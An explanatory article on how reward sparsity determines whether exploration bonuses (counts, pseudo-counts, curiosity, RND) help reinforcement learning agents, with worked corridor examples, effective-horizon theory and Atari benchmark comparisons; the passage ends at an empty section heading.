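# How reward structure decides whether exploration bonuses help reinforcement learners

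## What an exploration bonus is and what it adds to the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. An exploration bonus is extra reward that the program computes for itself and adds to the reward from the task. The bonus is large in unfamiliar situations and small in familiar ones. Researchers use bonuses mainly on tasks that rarely give reward, such as video games with many rooms and few points, where a program that seeks only points may play for a very long time without scoring. A bonus helps a great deal on some tasks and hinders learning on others, and much of the difference comes from how the task gives reward.

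### Agents, rewards and returns

The learning program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each time step the agent observes the current state (in a video game, usually the last few screen images), picks an action, and receives the next state and a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for picking actions given the state. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, defines the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

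Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from time t onwards is

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

In Murphy's example, the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1.0 adds 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 to the return if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This gives the agent a mild incentive to take the shorter route. With γ = 0, the agent would consider only the next reward.

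The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. Many methods learn an estimate of this, or of the value of each action in each state, written Q(s, a). One standard method, Q-learning, moves Q(s, a) after every step towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The state just before a reward gains value first, then the state before that one, and so on back towards the start. This process can't begin until the agent has found its first reward.

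Many tasks come in episodes, as when a game ends and the agent starts a new one. Mathematically, the end of an episode is an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward, so the return stops growing there.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never discover that another action is better. The usual minimal remedy is ε-greedy exploration: the agent takes the action that looks best, except that with small probability ε it picks an action at random. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the best-looking action gets probability 0.925 and each of the others 0.025. In practice ε often starts high and falls. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, lowered it from 1 to 0.01 over a million frames of play. The random moves don't depend on what the agent has already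 tried, so an action taken ten thousand times in some state is as likely to be picked at random as one never taken there. They also come one at a time, so the agent tends to move back and forth near places it already knows.

Whether dithering is good enough depends on the reward. Dense reward, such as a running game score or the distance between a robot's arm and the object it should reach, arrives often and starts early in learning. Sparse reward arrives rarely and after long action sequences. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a navigation task with very sparse reward, built on the shooter game Doom. The agent gets +1 for finding a vest in a nine-room map and zero for everything else, and the shortest route from the farthest room takes roughly 350 steps.

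### The mixed objective

Bonus methods mostly leave the learning algorithm alone and change the number it learns from. In the notation of Ali Taïga and colleagues, the agent trains at each step on

r = e + βi

where e is the extrinsic reward, which the environment or task designer supplies, i is the exploration bonus (also called the intrinsic reward), and β is a positive scaling parameter. This sum is the mixed objective. It has aged well: *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) and *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both start from it, give or take the letters.

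β sets the exchange rate between novelty and task reward. At β = 0 the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner, and at a large enough β the task reward hardly affects what it does. If the designer removes e altogether, what remains is a purely curious agent, which learns from the bonus alone.

Nobody has a formula for the right β on a new task, so people search for it. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, chose 0.05 after a coarse sweep on Atari 2600 games, a common test bed. The effect of a fixed β can also change, because the raw size of some bonuses varies between environments and during training. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, therefore divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns. Another option is to shrink β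 over time. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows for this, arguing that a bonus changes the original reward function and should fade to zero once the agent understands how its surroundings behave. Until the bonus fades, the policy that is best for the sum of reward and bonus may not be best for the task, as Yuan (2022) points out in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*.

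The bonus enters the return as well as the immediate reward. Value estimates therefore propagate novelty backwards just as they propagate points, so a familiar corridor gains value if it leads to a room the agent has not seen. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes one of the bonuses below as a local novelty signal, and the value function as a prediction of how much of that signal the agent will accumulate later. An ε-greedy agent has no equivalent prediction of future novelty. An agent with a bonus can learn to take twenty familiar steps in a row because the twenty-first leads somewhere new.

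### Counting visits

The most direct way to compute a bonus is to keep a tally. If the agent has visited state s a total of n times, the bonus is 1/√n. Some methods use 1/n instead, which fades faster:

| Visits to the state (n) | Bonus 1/√n | Bonus 1/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

An invented example shows how β and the extrinsic reward together determine where the agent goes. Suppose a corridor gives an extrinsic reward of 0.15 per visit, and the agent has visited it so often that its bonus is negligible. A side room gives no extrinsic reward. With the 1/√n bonus and β = 1, the side room's bonus is 0.20 on the 25th visit and 0.10 on the 100th, falling below the corridor's 0.15 at the 45th. With β = 0.1, even the first visit gives a bonus of only 0.10, so an agent that considers only the next step's reward never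 goes in. The smaller β saves the agent 44 wasted visits if the side room is empty, but makes it miss the treasure if the room leads to a treasure chamber.

Bellemare and colleagues give a statistical reason for the square root. The width of a confidence interval around what the agent has measured shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of visits, so a bonus of β/√n is roughly proportional to how wrong the agent could still be. They build on a 2008 method by Strehl and Littman that adds β/√n for each state-action pair and has a proven limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. They also cite a proof by Kolter and Ng (2009) that no bonus bounded by a multiple of 1/n can provide such a guarantee, essentially because the agent stops exploring too early.

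### Counts for states that never repeat

Counting visits to each state works when there are few enough states to list. It fails when the states are screen images, because a moved car or a changed score digit makes a new image, so nearly every state has a count of zero. Bellemare and colleagues instead compute a pseudo-count from a density model, which is any model that assigns each state a probability based on the states seen so far.

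1. Read off the probability ρ that the model assigns to the state s.
2. Train the model on s once more and read off the new probability ρ′.
3. Treat both numbers as if they came from a tally, with N̂ visits to s out of n̂ in total, where one more visit raises each count by one: ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).
4. Solve the two equations for the pseudo-count: N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If s resembles much of the data the model has been trained on, observing it again barely changes its probability, so the denominator is tiny and N̂ is large. An unfamiliar s has a small N̂ because observing it raises its probability by a large proportion.

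Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, give a small example with four possible observations. The model adds one to each observation's count before computing probabilities, so each starts with probability ρ = 1/4. Seeing an observation once raises its probability to ρ′ = 2/5. The pseudo-count is then (1/4 × 3/5)/(2/5 − 1/4) = 0.15/0.15 = 1. In general, this model gives a pseudo-count of N + 1, where N is the true count, and the bonus is 1/√(N + 1).

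In real games, pseudo-counts match true counts less closely. Bellemare and colleagues tested theirs on *Freeway*, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, using a scripted player that alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking upwards for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was close to zero at the first crossing and rose roughly in line with the true count. It also rose slightly while the chicken was only waiting, because the screens for waiting and for reaching the far side look partly alike. By the end, the chicken had been at the start position about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of those figures, but they were in the right order, which matters more for steering an agent than their exact size.

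The bonus used in training was β/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the state's pseudo-count and β = 0.05. The 0.01 keeps the bonus finite for a new state, where it is 0.5. The bonus falls to about 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 at 100, so most of the drop comes with the first visit.

### Errors of prediction

Counts measure how often the agent has visited a state. Curiosity, in the technical sense, is a bonus based on how badly the agent predicts what it observes. A model trained on the agent's own experience should predict well where the agent has spent time and badly elsewhere.

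The obvious version would predict the next screen image pixel by pixel and use the error as the bonus. Pathak and colleagues explain what goes wrong with an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. It cannot predict where each leaf will be, the error stays high, and it goes on earning a bonus for something that has no bearing on it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module predicts in a space of learned features instead. A neural network φ turns each image into a list of 288 numbers. A second network, the inverse model, receives the features of two successive states, φ(s_t) and φ(s_{t+1}), and has to work out which action the agent took between them. Training on this puzzle shapes φ. Features that help to identify the action survive, while the position of the leaves gives no help and φ has no reason to encode it. A third network, the forward model, receives φ(s_t) and the action a_t and produces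 a guess φ̂(s_{t+1}) at the features of the next state. The bonus is the squared error of that guess,

i = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

where η is another scaling factor. All the networks go on training while the agent plays, so a transition that it has been through many times becomes predictable and stops paying.

The choice of features determines what counts as surprising, and each option has drawbacks. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) say in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that features should be compact, keep all the important information, and stay stable during training. Features from an inverse model are compact, but they keep changing as φ is trained, and they may leave out things that matter to the agent but that it cannot immediately affect. Raw pixels are stable and keep everything, but they are hard to predict. A network with fixed random weights also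 gives stable features, but it may lose important information. Even with good features, an agent that can set off random events can still collect bonuses from them.

Random network distillation, or RND, drops the prediction of the future altogether. Burda and colleagues take two neural networks. The target network f has random weights, which stay fixed for the whole of training, and it turns an observation x into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor network f̂ trains on the observations that the agent collects, and its only job is to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the remaining error,

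i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The error in copying an arbitrary function can measure novelty because a network tends to be accurate on inputs like those it has trained on and inaccurate on others. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by training a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit, then measuring its error on new images of that other digit. The error fell steadily as the number of training examples of that digit rose, much as a count bonus falls with visits. They also note that a strong enough optimiser could find a predictor that matches the target everywhere, which would remove the bonus even for states the agent had never seen. Ordinary gradient training did not generalise that far on the digits.

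A prediction error can be high because the predictor has seen few similar examples, because the quantity it predicts is random, because it lacks the information or capacity to get the prediction right, or because training has failed to find a good solution. An exploration bonus should respond only to the shortage of examples. RND has the advantage of removing randomness and lack of capacity as causes, because the predicted quantity is a fixed function of the observation and the designer can choose a predictor architecture that is able to represent it. However, the target network's weights cannot adapt to the scale of the images, so Burda and colleagues have to normalise every observation first. Otherwise, the target network's output may hardly vary from one image to the next.

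### What the bonus leaves out

None of the four formulas contains the extrinsic reward or any other information about the task's goal. A visit count, a density model, a forward model and an RND predictor all depend on what the agent has seen. The designer's choice of features or density model affects which states look alike, but the goal enters only through e. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly describes extrinsic reward as directly related to the task objective and intrinsic reward as often separate from it.

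Burda and colleagues plotted the RND bonus through one episode of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game set in a maze of rooms with traps. The bonus spikes when the agent picks up an object, narrowly escapes an enemy, or loses a life. It is high for all three events because they are rare, although a player who wants a high score would rank them very differently.

An agent can earn a high bonus and still learn less than it could. Viteri and colleagues built an environment in which the agent chooses once, at the start, between finding out whether an alarm will ever ring and keeping a display of random digits and colours switched on. Every policy that maximises their count-based bonus over a horizon of 64 steps or more chooses the display.

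A bonus pushes the agent towards whatever is new to it, and whether that serves the designer's purpose depends on several features of the task. One is how likely the agent is to find the extrinsic reward by chance. Another is what ends an episode, and whether the agent receives a termination signal telling it that the episode has ended. It also matters whether unfamiliar states lie along the route to the goal, and whether leaving the intended path means losing points, losing a life or simply getting stuck. In some tasks, no amount of exploring would reveal the goal, because only the people who set the task know it and they have to supply it.

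## Rewards that are hard to find by chance

An agent in a corridor of N cells has two actions in each cell. One leads to the next cell and the other ends the episode. The only reward is +1 for moving forward out of the last cell. An agent that acts at random makes all N choices correctly with probability 2^-N. With N = 10, that happens about once in 1,024 episodes, which a simulator can run quickly. With N = 20 it happens about once in 1,048,576 episodes, and with N = 30 about once in a billion.

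ε-greedy exploration doesn't help. Before the first reward, Q-learning has only zeros to pass back, so no action looks better than another. If the agent breaks ties at random, its chances are the same 2^-N. If it has an arbitrary favourite action in each cell, its chances are usually lower still, unless most of those favourites happen to be right. It learns nothing from near misses either, because an episode with 19 correct choices out of 20 earns zero, exactly like one that fails in the first cell.

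### How a count bonus shortens the search

With a count bonus for each action in each cell, an idealised agent that remembers where every action has led can plan a route to whatever it has tried least. If its first action in the first cell is wrong, the episode ends. In the next episode the other action has the larger bonus, so the agent takes it and reaches the second cell, where both actions are new. Each failed episode rules out one wrong action for good, and there are only N wrong actions, so the agent reaches the reward by episode N + 1.

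For N = 20, that means at most 21 episodes and 230 steps, of which the failures take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 and the success takes 20. The random agent needs about two million steps on average, even though most of its episodes end within a step or two.

This argument extends to any deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives a bound of S·A·T steps for R-MAX, an algorithm that treats untried actions as if they gave the maximum reward. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the length of an episode. Roughly, R-MAX needs at most one episode for each of the S·A state-action pairs. For the 20-cell corridor, the bound is 20 × 2 × 20 = 800 steps. Doubling the corridor's length multiplies this bound by four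 but multiplies the random agent's search time by about a million.

The polynomial bound depends on several assumptions, most importantly that S is small. If every sequence of actions led to its own state, S would be about A^T and the bound would be exponential again. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm there is some deterministic environment where it needs about T·A^T/2 steps to have an even chance of finding the best policy. When only one sequence of actions is rewarded and the agent can't tell a promising start from a hopeless one, it may have to try almost every sequence.

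The agent also has to recognise states it has visited before. The proven guarantees for count bonuses apply to environments whose states fit in a table. Bellemare and colleagues expected pseudo-counts to support similar proofs for larger environments, but didn't provide one.

The bonus also has to spread back through the value estimates fast enough to influence choices many steps earlier, and even the choice of learning rate can ruin the guarantee. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) discusses learning rates of about 1/m on the m-th visit, which weight all episodes equally. Early episodes, whose value estimates are poor, then keep too much influence, and the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

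Finally, the bonus elsewhere has to shrink. A random display in the corridor's first cell, like the one in Viteri and colleagues' alarm environment, could delay a count-based agent for a long time.

### The effective horizon

Most tasks are much easier than the corridor. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning, which combines neural networks with random exploration, solves many games where A^T is astronomically large. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed the effective horizon to separate these games from the ones where it fails. The effective horizon is roughly how far ahead an agent must plan exhaustively before random play is enough to rank its actions correctly.

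They define it through a deliberately simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP):

1. From the current state, list every possible sequence of k actions. There are A^k of them.
2. Try each sequence m times, continue with random actions until the episode ends, and average the returns.
3. Adopt the first action of the best sequence, move to the next state, and repeat.

An episode has T actions to settle and every trial takes up to T steps, so the total cost is T²·A^k·m. Writing m as a power of A turns this into T²·A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon is the smallest exponent that works,

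H = min_k (k + log_A m_k)

where m_k is the smallest number of trials per sequence with which GORP has at least an even chance of finding the optimal policy. Looking further ahead raises k but may reduce the number of random trials.

In the 20-cell corridor, random play after a correct first action reaches the reward once in 524,288 attempts, and after a wrong one never. The agent can spend its effort on repeated trials or on longer planned sequences, but the exponent comes out near 20 either way. Changing only the reward gives a very different result:

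| Reward in the 20-cell corridor | Effective horizon H | GORP's cost, T²·A^H | R-MAX bound, S·A·T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 at the far end only | about 20 | hundreds of millions of steps | 800 |
| +1 for each correct choice | 1 | 800 | 800 |
| The same points, paid when the episode ends | 1 | 800 | 800 |

In the third version, the reward arrives only once per episode, but a single random trial of each action is enough to tell good from bad, because an agent that starts correctly always ends up with more points. This matters for how "sparse" should be defined, since a rare or late reward is hard to find only if random play seldom earns more after a good action than after a bad one. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same comparison more generally.

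The last column is the same in every row because S·A·T doesn't include the reward. Systematic exploration needs enough experience to try everything, while the amount random exploration needs depends on where the designer has put the rewards. On these idealised figures, a bonus saves an enormous amount of experience in the first corridor and none in the other two.

To test the measure on real benchmarks, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic environments drawn from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of Procgen (a suite of arcade-style games) and 33 MiniGrid gridworlds. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps. They used a program to list every reachable state in each environment, up to tens of millions, so they could calculate the bounds exactly. They then trained two standard agents without exploration bonuses on each environment for five million steps. PPO (Proximal Policy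 Optimization) adjusts its policy directly, and DQN is a neural-network version of Q-learning.

In 104 of the 155 environments, the best policy is to take the action after which random play scores highest. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. Among the environments each agent solved, the bound T²·A^H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed, compared with 0.26 and 0.31 for S·A·T. The two agents' step counts had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, so the bound predicts each agent's step count about as well as the other agent's step count does. With the best threshold, the bound also sorted environments into solved and unsolved with 86% accuracy.

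In practice, learning can take far fewer steps than the worst case. Over the first 50 steps of *Freeway*, H is at most 10.2. Both agents solve this stretch in under 1.5 million training steps, whereas the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵.

Calculating the measure requires a complete table of the environment, which nobody has for a full game of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The measure also doesn't account for generalisation, a neural network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

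The original definition also relied on actions having fixed results. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, removed that restriction with a related quantity,

H̄ = min_k [k + log_A(1/Δ_k²)]

Here Δ_k is the smallest gap in any state between the values of the best and next-best actions. These values are calculated with k steps of lookahead followed by random play, on a scale where total reward lies between 0 and 1. Smaller gaps take more samples to detect. With four actions and k = 1, the formula gives about 4.3 for a gap of 0.1 and about 11 for a gap of 0.001.

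SQIRL is an algorithm that collects data purely by random exploration and fits neural networks to it. It was tested on versions of the BRIDGE environments with sticky actions, where the agent's chosen action is replaced by its previous one a quarter of the time. SQIRL succeeded in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none of those where both failed. In some environments PPO or DQN succeeded and SQIRL didn't, so shallow lookahead over random play can't fully explain their success.

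### A maze and some Atari games

"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning", by Burda and colleagues, gives a clear demonstration of an exploration bonus at work in a deep learning agent. The agent started in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forwards, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned a reward of +1, and everything else earned zero. A quarter turn takes six turns in the same direction, and a random agent's left and right turns mostly cancel, so it is slow to get through even one doorway.

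PPO trained on the task reward alone never found the goal. With curiosity added, using either inverse-model or random features, the agent typically learned to reach it every time. The study's curves generally average only three runs, but that is enough to show a difference this large.

The same study tested curiosity on five Atari games with sparse rewards, and the results were much less clear. Burda and colleagues multiplied the bonus by 0.01 and added it to the score, without tuning. They report that the bonus improved results on four of the five games, though they describe the differences as not large. The mean score rose from 1,783 to 2,505 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and fell from 5,020 to 3,037 on *Private Eye*. On *Venture* it rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, which is the result when only one of three runs scores anything.

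The RND paper by Burda and colleagues made a more thorough comparison on six games, with nearly two billion frames of play per run in most experiments. The table gives final mean scores for PPO with and without the bonus:

| Game | No bonus | RND bonus | Average human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
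| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | -3 | 6,464 |

All six games were on the standard list of hard-exploration games, but the bonus made a large difference on only three. On *Gravitar*, plain PPO beat the average human, so it evidently found points without the bonus. Neither agent found a positive reward in *Pitfall!*, where points are very sparse and some mistakes lose points. The *Private Eye* results are hard to interpret because the bonus helped greatly here but hurt in the earlier study. Without a bonus, the score was 105 here and 5,020 in the earlier study, so differences in training matter at least as much as the bonus.

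*Montezuma's Revenge* fits the corridor picture well. Burda and colleagues note that random play typically takes a few hundred thousand steps to pick up the first key and a few million to get out of the first room. Several methods without any special exploration reliably reach about 2,500 points, almost exactly PPO's score, but chance gets them little further. Bellemare and colleagues had already trained an agent with a pseudo-count bonus to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames, when most published agents scored close to zero.

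The kind of bonus also matters. With a forward-model bonus in place of RND, the agent scored 400 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, well below the agent with no bonus. It settled into moving back and forth between two rooms, which kept the bonus high because sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether the next step would cross the boundary.

### Four keys and six doors

RND often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level but rarely finished it. The last room is behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key opens any one door. Opening a door earns points immediately. An agent that opens doors as it comes to them therefore reaches the last two without the keys it needs.

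According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the agent can succeed only if it visits at least 15 rooms, collects at least three of the four keys, and keeps two of them until the third-to-last room.

Extrinsic reward and novelty both favor using a key on an early door, even though saving it is the better strategy. Opening the door gives points and may reveal a new room, while walking past gives nothing for a long time. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND's bonus for saving keys is too small to outweigh the points lost by not using them, so the agent finds the strategy only occasionally, by chance. They describe RND as good at local exploration, such as whether to touch or avoid an object, but unable to handle decisions that must be coordinated over a long stretch of play.

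Measured by effective horizon, this is harder than a reward that is merely far away. Random play usually scores more after opening the door than after saving the key, so extra random trials only make the agent more confident in the wrong action. The agent would have to plan nearly to the end of the level to see that saving the key is better.

One remedy is to supply the missing knowledge by hand, as in one version of Go-Explore, a method that saves promising game states and returns to them. *TopoExplore* (2026) reuses that version's settings and lists a weight of 10 for a term that favours having more keys, compared with 0.3 and 0.1 for horizontal and vertical neighbours. To include the key term, a designer must already know a good deal about how to finish the level.

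### Results from 2025 and 2026

The RND scores date from 2018, and the best results on these games are now far higher. The biggest recent jump came from changing how the agent uses novelty. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, argue that training a policy to chase a bonus is wasteful, because the bonus keeps changing as the agent explores. Their method, Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), searches with many copies of the game at once:

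1. Each copy picks a random action and mostly holds it for a short burst of 3 to 20 steps.
2. Among the surviving copies, the algorithm selects the one with the highest score so far. RND error breaks ties, which are common when rewards are sparse.
3. Copies that have lost a life restart from the selected copy's state.
4. Every so often, all copies in a group restart from the best state found.

A random agent that always starts from the first cell of the corridor must make 20 correct choices in a row. If it can restart from the furthest cell it has reached, it needs two attempts per cell on average, or 40 in all.

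The search produces successful runs of the game but no policy. A second phase trains one with PPO, starting near the end of a successful run and gradually moving the starting point back. The table compares the resulting policies with RND, with two newer bonus-based methods, MEME and BYOL-Hindsight, and with Go-Explore without hand-built game knowledge:

| Method | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall!* | *Venture* |
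| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RND | 8,152 | -3 | 1,859 |
| MEME | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| BYOL-Hindsight (approximate) | 14,517 | 16,211 | 2,328 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
| GowU | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

These results aren't directly comparable, because GowU must restore saved states, which is easy in a simulator but usually impractical on a physical robot, and the other figures come from the methods' own papers. GowU's second phase also takes far more computation than the search. The result still depends on novelty, though. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the uncertainty measure from the selection step on *Montezuma's Revenge*, exploration failed.

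Work on ordinary bonuses has produced smaller and more mixed gains. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports that an agent with a learning-progress bonus, which rewards improvement in its predictions, began to score on *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. A reimplementation of NGU, another bonus method, scored nothing in 50 million steps. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares RND with a method that computes its bonus directly on value estimates. On *Gravitar*, RND took a clear early lead and then lost it. The paper says it is hard to tell why an agent performs as it does in games this complex.

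Novelty bonuses alone are still not enough for longer games. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) finds that agents driven only by curiosity can't finish Game Boy games. The agents often learned one route to a single high-bonus event, such as entering a new map, and stopped there.

Small controlled environments are better for finding out why a bonus works. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested two bonuses with six types of neural network, running each combination ten times. In one environment, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can get further each time. The agent is rewarded only for finishing.

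Without a bonus, the five networks with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of test episodes. With a bonus called E3B, which measures novelty within the current episode, the best of them rose from 17% to 63%. Two older designs gained only 3 or 4 percentage points, and a network with no memory fell from 6% to almost zero. The idealised agent in the corridor depended on memory in the same way, because trying a new action is useful only if the agent remembers where the last one led.

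Malegaonkar and colleagues also added a tiny, frequent reward for stepping back onto squares the agent had already visited. This didn't change the best policy or make the goal easier to find. Without an exploration bonus, the success rate of the networks with memory dropped to between 2% and 7%. With the E3B bonus, they did about as well as when the reward was sparse.

An exploration bonus doesn't always help when reward is sparse. In one environment, the agent sees ten symbols on a fixed schedule and then has to repeat them in reverse order. Even when the whole reward came at the end, neither of the two bonuses tested changed the success rate by more than 8 percentage points. No action could reveal the symbols sooner, so the agent had nothing to explore.

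## What a bonus costs when the reward is easy to find

Suppose an agent can walk straight to a task reward of 1, or turn into a side corridor of 30 states that it has never seen. An episode is too short for both. Each corridor state gives a bonus of 0.1/√n on its n-th visit. If we ignore discounting and any bonus on the way to the task reward, the n-th trip down the corridor is worth

30 × 0.1/√n = 3/√n

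The first trip down the corridor earns a bonus of 3, the fourth 1.5 and the ninth 1. An agent that maximises the sum of reward and bonus therefore prefers the corridor for eight trips, giving up 8 points of task reward before the two options are equal on the ninth.

More generally, a policy B beats a policy A on the mixed objective whenever

β(I_B − I_A) > E_A − E_B

where E is a policy's extrinsic return and I is its return from the bonus. When reward is very hard to find, every policy the agent has tried earns about zero, so the right-hand side is close to zero and novelty decides, as the designer intended. Once the agent has found the best policy for the task, the bonus can only leave the choice alone or make it worse.

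The loss depends on the scale of the bonus relative to the task reward. Doubling the bonus to 0.2/√n raises the number of wasted trips from 8 to 35, because the break-even point grows with the square of the bonus. With the original bonus, the agent would waste 899 trips if the designer had set the reward for the same task at 0.1, and none if the reward were 10.

The delay also grows with the number of distractions. With 5,000 such corridors, the agent makes 8 × 5,000 = 40,000 trips, or about 1.2 million steps, before it prefers the task to all of them. With RND, the detour could be shorter if the corridors look alike, but the bonus may never fade if they keep changing.

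Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small grid world. The agent earns +1 for every time step it spends at a goal near the top. A corridor along the bottom contains red dots that move to new random positions in each episode, so they keep producing a random network distillation (RND) bonus throughout training. Over five runs, the agent with the bonus earned less task reward than the agent without it. The agent without the bonus wasn't perfect either, possibly because it never reached the goal in some runs.

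### One learning agent on sixty Atari games

Published scores for exploration bonuses often come from different learning algorithms and very different amounts of training, so it is hard to tell what the bonus contributed. In 2019, Ali Taïga and colleagues compared several bonuses by attaching each one to the same agent, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They trained every agent for 200 million frames and tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*. They also ran Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration and with NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights and leaves the reward unchanged.

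The exploration bonuses helped on *Montezuma's Revenge*. On five of the six other hard-exploration games, they did about as well as ε-greedy, and on easier games they typically lowered the score.

*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), the full version of the study, covers 60 games and reaches a milder conclusion about the easy ones. Bonuses raised the score on a few games and lowered it by a roughly equal amount on others. The table shows selected scores after 200 million frames, including some of the extremes. The "hard" and "easy" labels come from Bellemare and colleagues.

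| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-count | RND | Curiosity (ICM) | NoisyNets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* (hard) | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| *Venture* (hard) | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| *Gravitar* (hard) | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| *Seaquest* (easy) | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,821 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
| *Space Invaders* (easy) | 4,172 | 2,229 | 3,232 | 4,936 | 9,719 |
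| *Chopper Command* (easy) | 12,578 | 12,133 | 2,675 | 11,595 | 9,556 |
| *Enduro* (easy) | 2,153 | 2,185 | 2,176 | 32 | 2,264 |
| *James Bond* (easy) | 722 | 1,094 | 840 | 935 | 828 |

On *Venture*, one of the hard games, PPO without a bonus scored nothing in Burda and colleagues' RND experiments, yet Rainbow with plain ε-greedy exploration scored 1,592. So whether a reward counts as hard to find depends partly on the learning algorithm. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's replay buffer may partly substitute for a bonus. Rainbow stores past transitions in the buffer and trains more often on the important ones, so it can learn from a rare event many times without having to repeat it.

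Which bonus hurts the agent varies from one easy game to another. On *Chopper Command*, RND lowers the agent's score by nearly four-fifths, while the pseudo-count bonus does little harm. On *Enduro*, the curiosity bonus does the damage, which grows with training: the score was 1,683 after 50 million frames, 238 after 100 million and 32 after 200 million. If the bonus only caused some unnecessary exploration early in training, the score should have recovered.

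Tuning on *Montezuma's Revenge* might have made the bonuses too strong for other games. Ali Taïga and colleagues checked this by tuning the pseudo-count and RND bonuses again on five other games, including *Pong* and *Breakout*. Scores rose on the tuning games. On *Seaquest*, the pseudo-count bonus's improvement over ε-greedy rose from 120% to 140%. But neither bonus did better on other easy games. The check is weaker for RND than for pseudo-counts because the second search chose the same RND weight as the first, 0.00005, which was the smallest value in the search. A smaller weight might have done less harm.

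Longer training didn't fix the bonuses' poor results. Over a billion frames, scores on the easier games kept rising for every method, but scores on the hard games mostly levelled off or fell, with the exception of RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

These experiments test the bonus formulas without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues combined with RND, so the full RND agent could still do better. NoisyNets was the only method that improved on ε-greedy by a significant margin across the 60 games. It adds no bonus, so it can't pull the agent towards a different objective. Its advantage may not carry over to other learning algorithms, since Chen and colleagues found no consistent gain when they added it to PPO.

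### *James Bond* and the size of a point

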